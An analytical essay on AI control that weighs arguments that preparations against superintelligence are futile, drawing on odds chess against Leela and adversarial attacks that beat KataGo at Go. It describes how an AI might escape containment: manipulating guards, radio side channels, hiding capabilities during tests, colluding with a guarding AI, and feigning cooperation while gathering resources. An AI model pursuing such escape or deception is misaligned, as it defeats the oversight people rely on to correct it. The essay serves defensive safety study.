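# Safety preparations that remain useful against a far more capable AI

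## Why preparing against a superior intelligence is said to be pointless

AI developers and safety researchers have proposed many precautions in case an advanced AI system acts against its makers' wishes. These include running the system on computers with no internet connection, monitoring what it does, keeping certain knowledge from it, and arranging for it to stop when it crosses a set limit. People disagree about whether any of these would be worth doing against a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Some think such an AI would find a way around whatever its makers had prepared, so the only things that could help are giving it the right goals or not building it.

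The adversary is whoever a defence has to stop, in this case the AI. The capability gap is how much more capable the adversary is than the defenders at a particular contest. It varies between contests, so an adversary that is far better than the defenders at chess has no advantage at guessing a random number.

Step by step, the case against preparing goes like this:

1. A more capable agent searches more plans than a less capable one, and judges them better.
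2. The defenders could not have foreseen some of these plans, and could not recognise them in time once the agent had begun.
3. The agent needs only one success.
4. So no preparation by the weaker side changes the outcome.

### Who holds the premises, and in what words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the first two steps bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. "A powerful AI searches parts of the option space we don't," he writes, so people can't foresee all its options. He also doesn't think people could inspect its proposals and approve only the harmless ones, because a proposal takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands. If humans can work out everything a plan will do before it runs, he argues, the AI that produced it is weaker than they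 are in that domain.

Yudkowsky gives the example of showing an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with the complete design, that person would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws that nobody knew then. He expects a superintelligence to be able to act on human minds in ways we would understand no better, since those minds are prone to illusions and hypnosis and science understands them poorly. An isolated AI could therefore get out through the people guarding it, so he concludes that "AI-boxing can only work on relatively weak AGIs."

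The third step, that the AI needs to succeed only once, appears in *AGI Ruin* as the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failures, but if the first AI able to kill everyone has that goal, no one survives to learn from the failure. Repeated attempts also make an escape likely if failed ones have no consequences for the AI. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. But if the AI's makers notice the second attempt and switch it off, the other 498 never happen. The third step therefore depends on the second, because one success is enough only for an adversary whose failures go unnoticed or unpunished.

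Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is the "one easy call" about superhuman AI, that by default its makers lose control of it. The chapter on a conflict between humans and such an AI is titled "We'd Lose". The book's website uses slightly milder language in its *Resources for Chapter 6*, which describe trying to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence as "a dicey affair". A reviewer for Lawfare found Yudkowsky's pessimism unchanged since 2022.

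Some critics accept that a superintelligence could probably kill us. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, calls this the strongest argument in the book it reviews, though it wants other assumptions defended much more fully. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies, applies the idea to politics, arguing that the first agent with a decisive edge can make formal checks and balances "practically irrelevant".

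However, *AGI Ruin* opens by saying that nothing it discusses is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to work. His claim is about what they will manage in time, on the first attempt and without that textbook.

The absolute form of the argument also doesn't follow from its premises. They imply only that the defenders can never be sure they have thought of everything, and a plan they failed to think of can still fail. The conclusion also requires that, whatever the defenders prepare, at least one winning plan remains and the AI can find it. That is true of some contests and false of others, as Yudkowsky concedes when he allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at tic-tac-toe, a game that two competent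 players always draw. He replies that the real contest would take place in "an incredibly complicated domain you understand poorly". That seems right about human minds, but much less clearly right about every lock, protocol and physical process that an AI might have to get through, and each of those needs looking at separately.

### The grandmaster and the amateur

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, compares humanity facing a far more capable AI to a chess amateur facing a grandmaster. He sees no use in going through the details of the fight, because the amateur should not expect to win. The comparison is persuasive because it separates predicting who will win from predicting how, which people often confuse. Spectators can predict that the grandmaster will win, even though they would need a grandmaster's skill to predict the winning moves.

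The Elo rating system puts numbers on this. A player's Elo rating is a measure of playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the players' average score, with a win counting 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player whose opponent's rating is d points higher:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a chess player's expected score against an equally rated opponent is one half. Against an opponent rated 400 points higher it is 1/11, or about one point in eleven games. Each further 400 points divides the expected score by roughly ten, so at a gap of 2,000 points it is 1/100,001, or about one point in a hundred thousand games. If a superintelligence is that far above us, a few more months of preparation looks pointless.

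People also tend to underestimate such gaps when they are on the weaker side. In the parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a chess player called Mr. Humman supposes that a stronger player, Mr. Assi, has played perhaps two or three times as many games as he has. He reasons that this can't matter much, because the most important lessons come first. When a young woman asks whether he would like to bet money on beating Mr. Assi, he declines.

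The formula should be applied to AI with care, for two reasons. First, its predictions for very large rating gaps are extrapolations. Players 2,000 points apart seldom meet in serious games, and a result as rare as one in a hundred thousand would depend on accidents, such as illness or a software bug, that ratings don't measure. Second, and more important, a rating describes strength in one particular game, where both sides start with the same pieces, see the whole board and move in turn. Preparing against an AI means trying to change those terms before play begins, for example by giving it fewer pieces or choosing a game in which extra skill soon stops helping. The formula predicts the effect of a rating gap under fixed terms, not the effect of changing them. Experiments in which a chess engine starts without some of its pieces test the first of these changes directly.

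### Carlsmith's version

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025) separates controlling what an AI wants from controlling what it is able to do. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he identifies "superhuman strategies" as the main difficulty in controlling what an AI is able to do. These are strategies that humans either could not have come up with themselves or can't recognise as a problem while the AI is carrying them out. Blocking routes in advance fails against the first kind, and watching the AI fails against the second.

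He adds a case that makes the defenders' position look even worse. Of two equally skilled museum robbers, one is hired to protect a painting from the other. The guard may see at once that there are far too many ways to steal it, most of which would look innocent until it was too late. The guard could have thought of any one of them but still can't block them all. Since the two are equally capable, part of what people attribute to superior intelligence is the ordinary advantage of an attacker who can choose among many routes. A defender can reduce that advantage by reducing the routes, for instance by moving the painting to a room with one door.

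Monitoring has practical limits too, even when overseers would recognize a bad action if they saw it. Suppose they can check only one action in a thousand. An AI that can escape in five bad actions has a 99.5% chance that none of them is checked. An AI that needs a thousand bad actions has about a 63% chance of being caught, but it may be able to take them all so quickly that the overseers respond too late. The AI may also hide its abilities during tests, and its reasoning is hard to read from outside.

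In Carlsmith's framework, an AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its environment. Developers can measure and predict capabilities, decline to train some of them, or try to remove knowledge after training. This approach stops working for a full superintelligence, more or less by definition, because a system that is no better than humans at hacking or persuasion doesn't count as one. Even then, how capable the system is can matter if weaker but still superhuman AIs are helping to defend against it.

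The environment leaves more room for preparation. It includes the AI's immediate surroundings, such as the security of the laboratory's computers and whether the AI can reach a network, spend money or run code. It also includes the wider world's biosecurity and readiness to respond if an AI escapes. In both settings, Carlsmith distinguishes oversight from other kinds of hardening, as one might distinguish a prison's guards from its bars. Unlike guards, bars can work even when nobody recognises an escape attempt, which is a reason to doubt that an inability to recognise the AI's strategies dooms every defence equally.

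Carlsmith formulates the claim as the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent can stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. If the hypothesis is true, human preparations alone can't be enough. Using a second superintelligence as a guard brings a new problem, because the two might make a deal, as Yudkowsky expects they would. In one of his examples, an AI that designs nanotechnology promises half the universe to the AI checking its designs, in return for approving them.

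In the second essay of the series, Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" but not obvious that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities rose very fast. When that agent arrived, somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, and those in the same company would have spent their time improving its security and testing its monitoring. Rival developers would also have strong systems. And nobody knows how much advantage a true superintelligence would have over a very large number of fast copies of an AI only slightly more capable than a human.

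He also lists things other than superintelligent agents that might hold one in check:

- AI systems that don't pursue long-term goals, which might still be excellent at finding flaws in code or spotting suspicious actions
- tools whose properties humans can verify for themselves
- humans, who start with the existing institutions and infrastructure
- contests that favour the defender so heavily that weaker minds can hold off stronger ones

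Verifiable tools and defender-friendly contests are the most important of these for the pointlessness argument, because they don't require the defenders to keep up with the AI. Any real example of either would refute the hypothesis for at least part of the problem, but wouldn't show that such examples add up to a complete defence. Carlsmith doesn't expect humans to build a complete defence unaided. He thinks that blocking every route open to a full superintelligence would take superhuman work, though not necessarily by another agent of the same sort. If that work had to come from AIs that might be colluding with the one under guard, he would consider it "an extremely dicey game". He is very sceptical of safety plans that need complete success here. So he accepts most of the argument's premises, but still recommends doing as much of this work as possible because partial success has some value.

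### Bostrom's four methods

Most of the defences in this debate come from a list in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls them capability control. John Danaher's chapter summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes all four and Bostrom's doubts about them. Boxing confines the AI physically or limits the information that passes in and out, in the extreme case to typed answers of "yes" or "no", but the AI could still manipulate the human at the keyboard. Incentive methods give the AI reasons to cooperate. In one of Bostrom's examples, the AI values only secret number sequences, which its makers hand over one at a time. The first gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on, so a long-range plot is never worth the risk of losing the next one. The AI might still come to distrust the people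 holding the numbers. Stunting gives the AI slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data, but too much makes it useless and too little leaves it able to overcome the handicap. Tripwires are preset conditions that trigger an alarm or a shutdown when the AI meets them, though a clever enough AI might find a way to avoid them. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's general expectation that a confined superintelligence will eventually escape ("sooner or later, it will out").

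### Three ways a preparation can be useful

The objection that a far more capable AI "would get out eventually" is serious if a defence has to last forever, but weak if it only has to last for a limited time. Much of the disagreement comes from treating all preparations as if they had the same purpose. They have at least three, and judging a defence means asking which of them it serves, on what assumptions and up to what capability gap.

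The most ambitious aim for a defence is to hold at any capability gap. A defence that does this provides a capability-independent guarantee, meaning that it works against every action the adversary could take, however clever, as long as certain stated assumptions are true. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe, which no opponent can beat, is a small example. The assumptions belong to the defence's threat model, a statement of what the adversary can do and what the defence relies on. A superior intelligence would look for a route that the threat model left out, called a side channel. Danaher's summary of Bostrom includes an example: an AI in a sealed room with no network connection might still transmit radio signals by moving electrons inside its own processors, so the room also needs a metal cage to block them. Danaher asks how many of his readers had thought of that before he mentioned it. Such guarantees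 hold against any clever action the threat model covers, but people still have to check that the model is true.

A preparation can have the more modest aim of increasing the capability advantage an adversary needs to win. Chess ratings show how the value of doing this depends on the size of the gap. Against an opponent rated 600 points higher, a handicap worth 400 rating points raises the weaker player's expected score from 3% to 24%, which might be well worth having. Against an opponent rated 2,000 points higher, the same handicap raises it from one point in 100,000 games to one in 10,000, and the weaker player still loses almost every game. People who expect the gap to be enormous from the start will therefore find such handicaps pointless, while those who expect it to open gradually will want as many as possible, though both may agree completely about how the defence works.

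Handicaps can also change what the AI chooses to do. In Carlsmith's account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best alternative. Suppose it values success at S, failure at F and ordinary cooperation at N, and thinks it would succeed with probability p. Going rogue is then worthwhile only if p is greater than (N − F)/(S − F). With values of 100 for success, 0 for failure and 60 for cooperation, the threshold is 60%. A defence that cuts p from 90% to 50% therefore makes cooperation the better option, even if it closes no route completely. The effect disappears if success is practically certain with or without the defence, or if the AI has little to lose by failing. The effect also depends on the AI weighing its options in roughly this way.

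The third job is to gain time or information while the gap in ability is still small. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem to "just stall" a superintelligence, much as slowing down AI research would, and that this helps in the short term while people look for something better. Carlsmith mainly hopes for this kind of benefit. AIs around the human level have fewer strategies that humans can't detect, so developers may be able to keep them in check by restricting their options, and then use their work to make the next generation safer. He wants developers to rely on this only temporarily, and thinks there should be a mature science of shaping what AIs want by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence.

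Yudkowsky also objects to the idea of buying time to learn from weaker systems. He thinks delay has a limit, because within about two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He also argues that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to superintelligence. One problem he considers is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. If that problem appears about as early as the average one, then around half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after it does. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to guess correctly what those problems are. Neither objection depends much on how cleverly a superintelligence could escape.

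## Chess against an engine that starts without some of its pieces

Chess players have long used odds games to make games between unequal opponents worth playing. The stronger side removes one or more of its own pieces before the first move. At knight odds it starts without a knight, and at queen odds without its queen, the most powerful piece. The other rules stay the same, so odds games measure fairly directly how much material makes up for a given difference in skill. If two players score evenly when the stronger one gives up a rook, the rook is worth as much as the gap between their ratings.

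Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, writes this trade as an equation. Leaving draws aside, let p be the chance that player 1 wins, s a player's rating, and R and Q the numbers of rooks and queens a player has on the board. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁(s₁ − s₂) + b₂(R₁ − R₂) + b₃(Q₁ − Q₂) + …

with similar terms for the other pieces. Pav estimates the coefficients from games on Lichess, a free online chess server. In this model an extra queen is worth b₃/b₁ rating points no matter who is playing, and enough extra material cancels any gap in skill. Real players don't have such a fixed exchange rate. Pav points out that skilled players make better use of an extra piece, and admits that he could not beat Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, even with an extra queen.

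### An amateur against Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess engine far stronger than any human. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal looked for the handicap at which an ordinary player could beat it. titotal was rated about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish 14 about 3,550. Under the Elo formula, titotal would win roughly one in 1.3 million games without a handicap.

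At queen odds, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other after blundering a queen. When Stockfish played without its two bishops, each side won two games. Rook odds were much harder. titotal lost about 20 games before drawing one and played about 30 more before winning one, for a win rate of around 2%. At knight odds, titotal lost every game. Four games are weak evidence, but the even score against Stockfish without its bishops suggests that the two bishops made up for a rating gap of about 2,450 points.

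titotal's method was to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full side has 39 points. At queen odds the human starts with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If all the knights and bishops then come off the board in equal exchanges, the score is 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. Exchanges also leave the engine fewer ways to set traps, because it needs pieces to trap pieces. They make the human's advantage larger and the game simpler at the same time.

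This also explains why the extra rook helped so little, even though the usual count values it only one point below two bishops. A rook starts shut in the corner and becomes most useful late in the game. titotal therefore had to play the opening on nearly equal terms, and by the time the extra rook could do anything, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

titotal offers the experiment as an answer to Miles's comparison of the amateur and the grandmaster. The same reasoning would have made it "obvious" that Stockfish could beat an 1100-rated player at queen odds, and it couldn't. At some level of imbalance, titotal argues, the task is too hard for any amount of intelligence.

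A player needs some skill to benefit from extra material. As a child, titotal often lost to a much stronger father even when the father started without his queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an International Master (the title just below grandmaster) facing a stronger opponent. It is worth about 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose a piece by accident anyway.

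A bigger problem with the experiment is that nobody designed Stockfish to play without a queen. The essay *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* describes a 1300-rated player who also beat Stockfish at queen odds, but rightly suspected that an engine trained to play with less material would beat him easily.

### An engine that plays for mistakes

Stockfish picks its moves by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. This works very well from an equal position. But when Stockfish starts without its queen, every move loses against perfect play, so the assumption gives it little help in choosing between them. Suppose one move sets a trap that a human would miss 30% of the time, but loses quickly if the human sees it. Another loses slowly and has a 5% chance of saving the game. An engine that assumes perfect replies will choose the slow loss, although the trap is six times as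 likely to save the game against a human.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine whose neural network learned chess mainly by playing against itself. Its developers adapted it to odds games in three stages, beginning with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote in April 2024 that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to sacrifice a couple of pawns on top of the missing piece to get any winning chances.

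*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers next retrained the network on knight-odds games between Leela and an engine that imitates strong human players. Kaufman, who runs the resulting bots on his home computers, says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games. Another developer says in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours in these games. The network therefore learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other, and can search for moves whose point a human is likely to miss.

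The third change was to the search. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) starts from the observation that the earlier odds bots played worse if they searched for too long. Leela explores possible continuations as a branching tree. In an ordinary search, both sides' choices shift towards the strongest moves, so the simulated opponent gets better the longer the engine searches. Joshi's version freezes the opponent's choices after a set number of visits to a position. If the search has by then tried a natural-looking reply 60% of the time and the best reply 40% of the time, it keeps those proportions, even if the natural reply turns out to be very bad. The engine continues to examine its own moves more deeply, while the simulated opponent keeps making mistakes that a longer search would have avoided.

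Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela eventually found the refutations of its own tricks when given more time, so it stopped playing them. With the new search, more time kept helping, and the bots gained about 150 rating points against humans online. Stockfish's poor results at queen odds are therefore weak evidence about the limits of skill. Unfamiliar starting positions probably contributed to those results, but Joshi's results show how much an engine can lose by playing as if its opponent will make no mistakes.

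### Results against strong players

Before this work, knight odds were enough for grandmasters to come out ahead of an engine. Marcogio9 reports that Komodo Dragon, another top engine, had 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses across three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. The retrained Leela then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Each player had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move.

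Humans did better in slow games. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) announced a knight-odds match between Leela and Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked for IBM on Deep Blue's 1997 rematch with Garry Kasparov. They played eight games, with an hour for each player plus 30 seconds a move. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records two wins for Benjamin, one for Leela and five draws, including the last game, which Leela drew from a losing endgame.

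In March 2025, shortly after the bots received the new search, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a human needed to break even with them in games of five minutes plus three seconds a move. His estimates were about 2550 for queen odds, 3050 for rook odds and 3200 for knight odds. Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131, so Kaufman expected even him to lose a blitz match at knight odds.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, tried all three. He drew the match at queen odds, which was played in very fast "bullet" games. In May 2025 he played 16 games at knight odds, with three minutes plus two seconds a move, and lost 14–2. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, calls this a good result, because other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% against the same version in 80 games, without a win. Nakamura then tried rook odds, where he expected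 the larger handicap to make more of a difference, and lost 9½–4½ (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the event that provides the best evidence from slow games at rook odds, held on 29 November 2025. Players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money gave them a reason to try hard. Leela replied at blitz speed, with one home computer running up to 12 games at once. In 31 rook-odds games, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average FIDE rating was 2166, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2321, the rating of a player who would be expected to get the same score against them. For a fair match at this time control, the developers now suggest an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

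Every player who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97% in that game on Lichess's measure, which uses Stockfish to judge how much each move gives away. Some players lost with accuracies as high as 90–92%. The result partly affects the measure, since throwing away a winning position lowers a player's accuracy. Still, even with an extra rook, these players had little room for error. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents overlooked something, and the winners were the ones who found ways to simplify.

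Early in 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game blitz match against a bot that starts without its queen while its opponent starts without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot, Leela, scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman therefore allowed slower games of three minutes plus one second a move, but several grandmasters still failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize, with a total score of 20 to 14 after losing on his first day. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, because it often closed the position and made its opponents give back material to break through.

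A second challenge, in which Leela starts without either knight, opened on 21 March 2026. The time limit is three minutes a game with no added time, and the prize goes to the first player who wins at least ten games and has a winning score overall. Kaufman thought winning it would probably take a player of Xiong's class, but International Master Kacper Drozdowski had already beaten the bot convincingly in slightly slower test games.

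### Why slow games favour the human

Leela's performance rating at rook odds was 2909 in blitz against top-50 grandmasters, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both settings, so almost all the extra time in Jerusalem went to the humans. They used it to check for traps, and an engine that starts a rook down usually can't win unless its opponent falls into traps.

The figure of 600 is rough because it comes from comparing different groups of players. Most of the Jerusalem players were between 12 and 23 years old, and improving juniors are often better than their official ratings. If these players were underrated, Leela's strength in slow games was higher than 2321 and the gap was smaller. Still, it seems clear that Leela does worse against humans in slow games than in blitz. Nakamura scored 12.5% at knight odds in blitz, while Benjamin, a much lower-rated player,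 scored 56% in slow games against a slightly earlier version. Kaufman thought ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make a knight-odds match about even for Nakamura.

This is also a reason not to read too much into the blitz results. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, which includes Kaufman (2026), the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objects that blitz proves little because people blunder so easily at that speed. Kaufman replies that slow games for money are harder to organise and easier to cheat in, and that readers should subtract several hundred points from the bot's rating for long games.

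Defenders preparing against a capable AI should probably count thinking time among their resources. One of titotal's readers argues that a real AI would act so fast that humans would seem like plants to it. If so, defenders who had to respond move by move would have much less time to think than blitz players, and would do better if they could slow the contest down or make most of their decisions beforehand.

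### A fixed handicap buys less over time

A missing knight helped Leela's opponents less in 2026 than in 2024, because Leela had improved while the rules of chess stayed the same. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, a forum discussion from July 2025, recalls that the developers first expected the bot to be a match for players rated around 2400 on Lichess when it started without one knight. By July 2025, it was easily beating players of that level without either knight.

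The effect of a handicap also depends on the engine. titotal estimates that playing without a queen lowered Stockfish's rating by about 1,150 points more than playing without a rook. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) suggests a rough rule of 70 rating points for each point of material, which would make that difference about 300 points for Leela, while Kaufman's blitz estimates put it at 500. The samples and conditions differ too much for a precise comparison, but extra material seems to help less against an engine that is good at playing without it.

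Leela may still improve. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could study a particular person's past games and aim for that person's usual mistakes, whereas its present training uses an average of many players. The same essay warns that the online results probably overstate Leela's strength, since people who start winning tend to stop or move on to a harder handicap, and many copy its fast pace. No current engine is perfect at ordinary chess either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position that Stockfish evaluates as winning, although a human can see at once that neither side can make progress. Stockfish still beats every human in normal games, because people who can spot the flaw rarely get a chance to use it. In Go, however, attackers did find positions of this sort and could steer superhuman programs into them.

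Some handicaps help the weaker player more than others with the same nominal value. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. After a few exchanges, Leela had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. The reader would expect to lose if Leela started without its queen and one knight instead. Both handicaps remove 12 points of material on the usual count, but the second leaves Leela two more pieces with which to create threats.

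I would guess something similar holds for an AI's affordances, the things it can do in its surroundings. If so, the number of options it has left may matter more than the total value of what its makers have taken away.

### How far the analogy goes

Chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board and know when the game has begun. A conflict with an AI might have none of these features. titotal concedes that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. titotal also concedes that having 30% more people would be a far smaller advantage than a queen, since generals have often won battles while badly outnumbered. A chess player without a queen can at best win one back by getting a pawn across the board, whereas an AI that starts with no money or network access might acquire both, copy itself or persuade some defenders to help it.

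The starting imbalance could also be much greater than in any of these games. titotal imagines an AI that people catch early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers, and that has to fight the combined armed forces of the world. titotal argues that it would be hard for the AI to stop a missile heading for its servers just by being smarter.

Another reader thinks the argument fails because a hostile AI would not be "caught early". The reader writes that such an AI "isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position". It would cooperate, quietly gather resources and reveal itself only once it was sure to win. In the chess analogy, the humans would learn they were playing only after the AI had regained its queen.

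That seems right as a criticism of any plan that relies on people rallying after an open attack. But it also makes early detection more valuable, because whether the defenders notice the AI while it is still weak decides whether they start with a huge advantage or none. It also favours advantages already in place, such as a ban on spending money, which can work before anyone suspects anything, like the bars of Carlsmith's prison. Hiding can hold the AI back too, since it has to keep doing its ordinary work and each secret attempt to gain resources risks exposing it. That risk depends partly on who is better at deception and at spotting it, and the more capable side would again have the advantage.

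## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In Go, a program that loses to ordinary amateurs has beaten a superhuman program without a handicap, whereas the amateur who beat Stockfish at chess needed a large one.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player removes an opponent's group from the board by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

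KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores the suggested moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it plays better the more positions it searches before each move.

### An opponent built to beat one program

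In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for an adversarial policy, a way of playing that makes a particular opponent blunder but may be useless against others. They trained a new neural network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new network learned only from its own side of the games, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as the chess odds bots search with a model of a fallible opponent. An untrained network would have lost every game to the full program, so the attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

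The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the attacker was ahead on points under the rules used for computer games. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 of the games that followed.

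A second attacker found a more serious weakness in the patched program. It builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges which group is in danger. The stones inside the ring can survive, or at least last long enough for the attacker to capture the ring first. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring. Its estimated probability of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

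This "cyclic" attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97% of games against the unpatched version searching 4,096 positions a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but very slowly. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions a move, and 72% of 50 when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a high-end home computer.

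The same attacker loses to human amateurs, who would have practically no chance against KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because it would have to place the attacker above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker. Miles's comparison of humanity with a chess amateur assumes that players can be ranked in a single order of skill, which is usually true in Go too, but not for these three players.

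### A human learns the trick

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to win in the same way without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat any opponent almost every time.

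The attack therefore relied on a general idea that a person could understand and use. It also worked beyond KataGo, as Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used it against the strong Go programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. But as far as the team knew, nobody had exploited the weakness in about three years of public use, although many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo and studied its games. People could easily copy the attack once a machine had found it, but that is only weak evidence that they could have found it themselves.

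### Repairs that stopped the old attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, using about half the compute of its first training. The attacker then won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

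Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the training on cyclic positions that KataGo's developers were already doing, which had more than doubled since May 2023. The second was a simulated arms race with nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team hoped this would make large rings easier to recognise.

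None of the three defences stopped newly trained attackers:

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
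| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network plays at a superhuman level when it searches only about 64 positions per move, so even the smaller search in the table is far more than it needs to beat people. The 27% comes from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. After this attack, Wu added examples of it to KataGo's training, but the May 2024 network still lost most of its games to another new attacker. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't measure KataGo's progress from year to year.

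The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. One attacker that had not taken part in the arms race won 81% of games against the final KataGo when it searched 512 positions a move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. That attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defence. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. In the arms race, the attacking side used 18 times as much computation as the defending side. The defences failed because they didn't carry over well from one kind of ring to the next.

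KataGo's developer gives a plausible reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings vary in size, in the room inside them, in whether they are racing to capture another group, and in many other ways, so there are many combinations. KataGo rarely creates any of them when it plays itself, so it has few examples to learn from, and what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer well enough. An attacker needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges.

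Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking back what it needs. KataGo's developer found that changing this rule didn't change the network's predictions for these positions. His best guess is that the rule matters too rarely for the network to have learned when it does.

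### Where KataGo stands in 2025 and 2026

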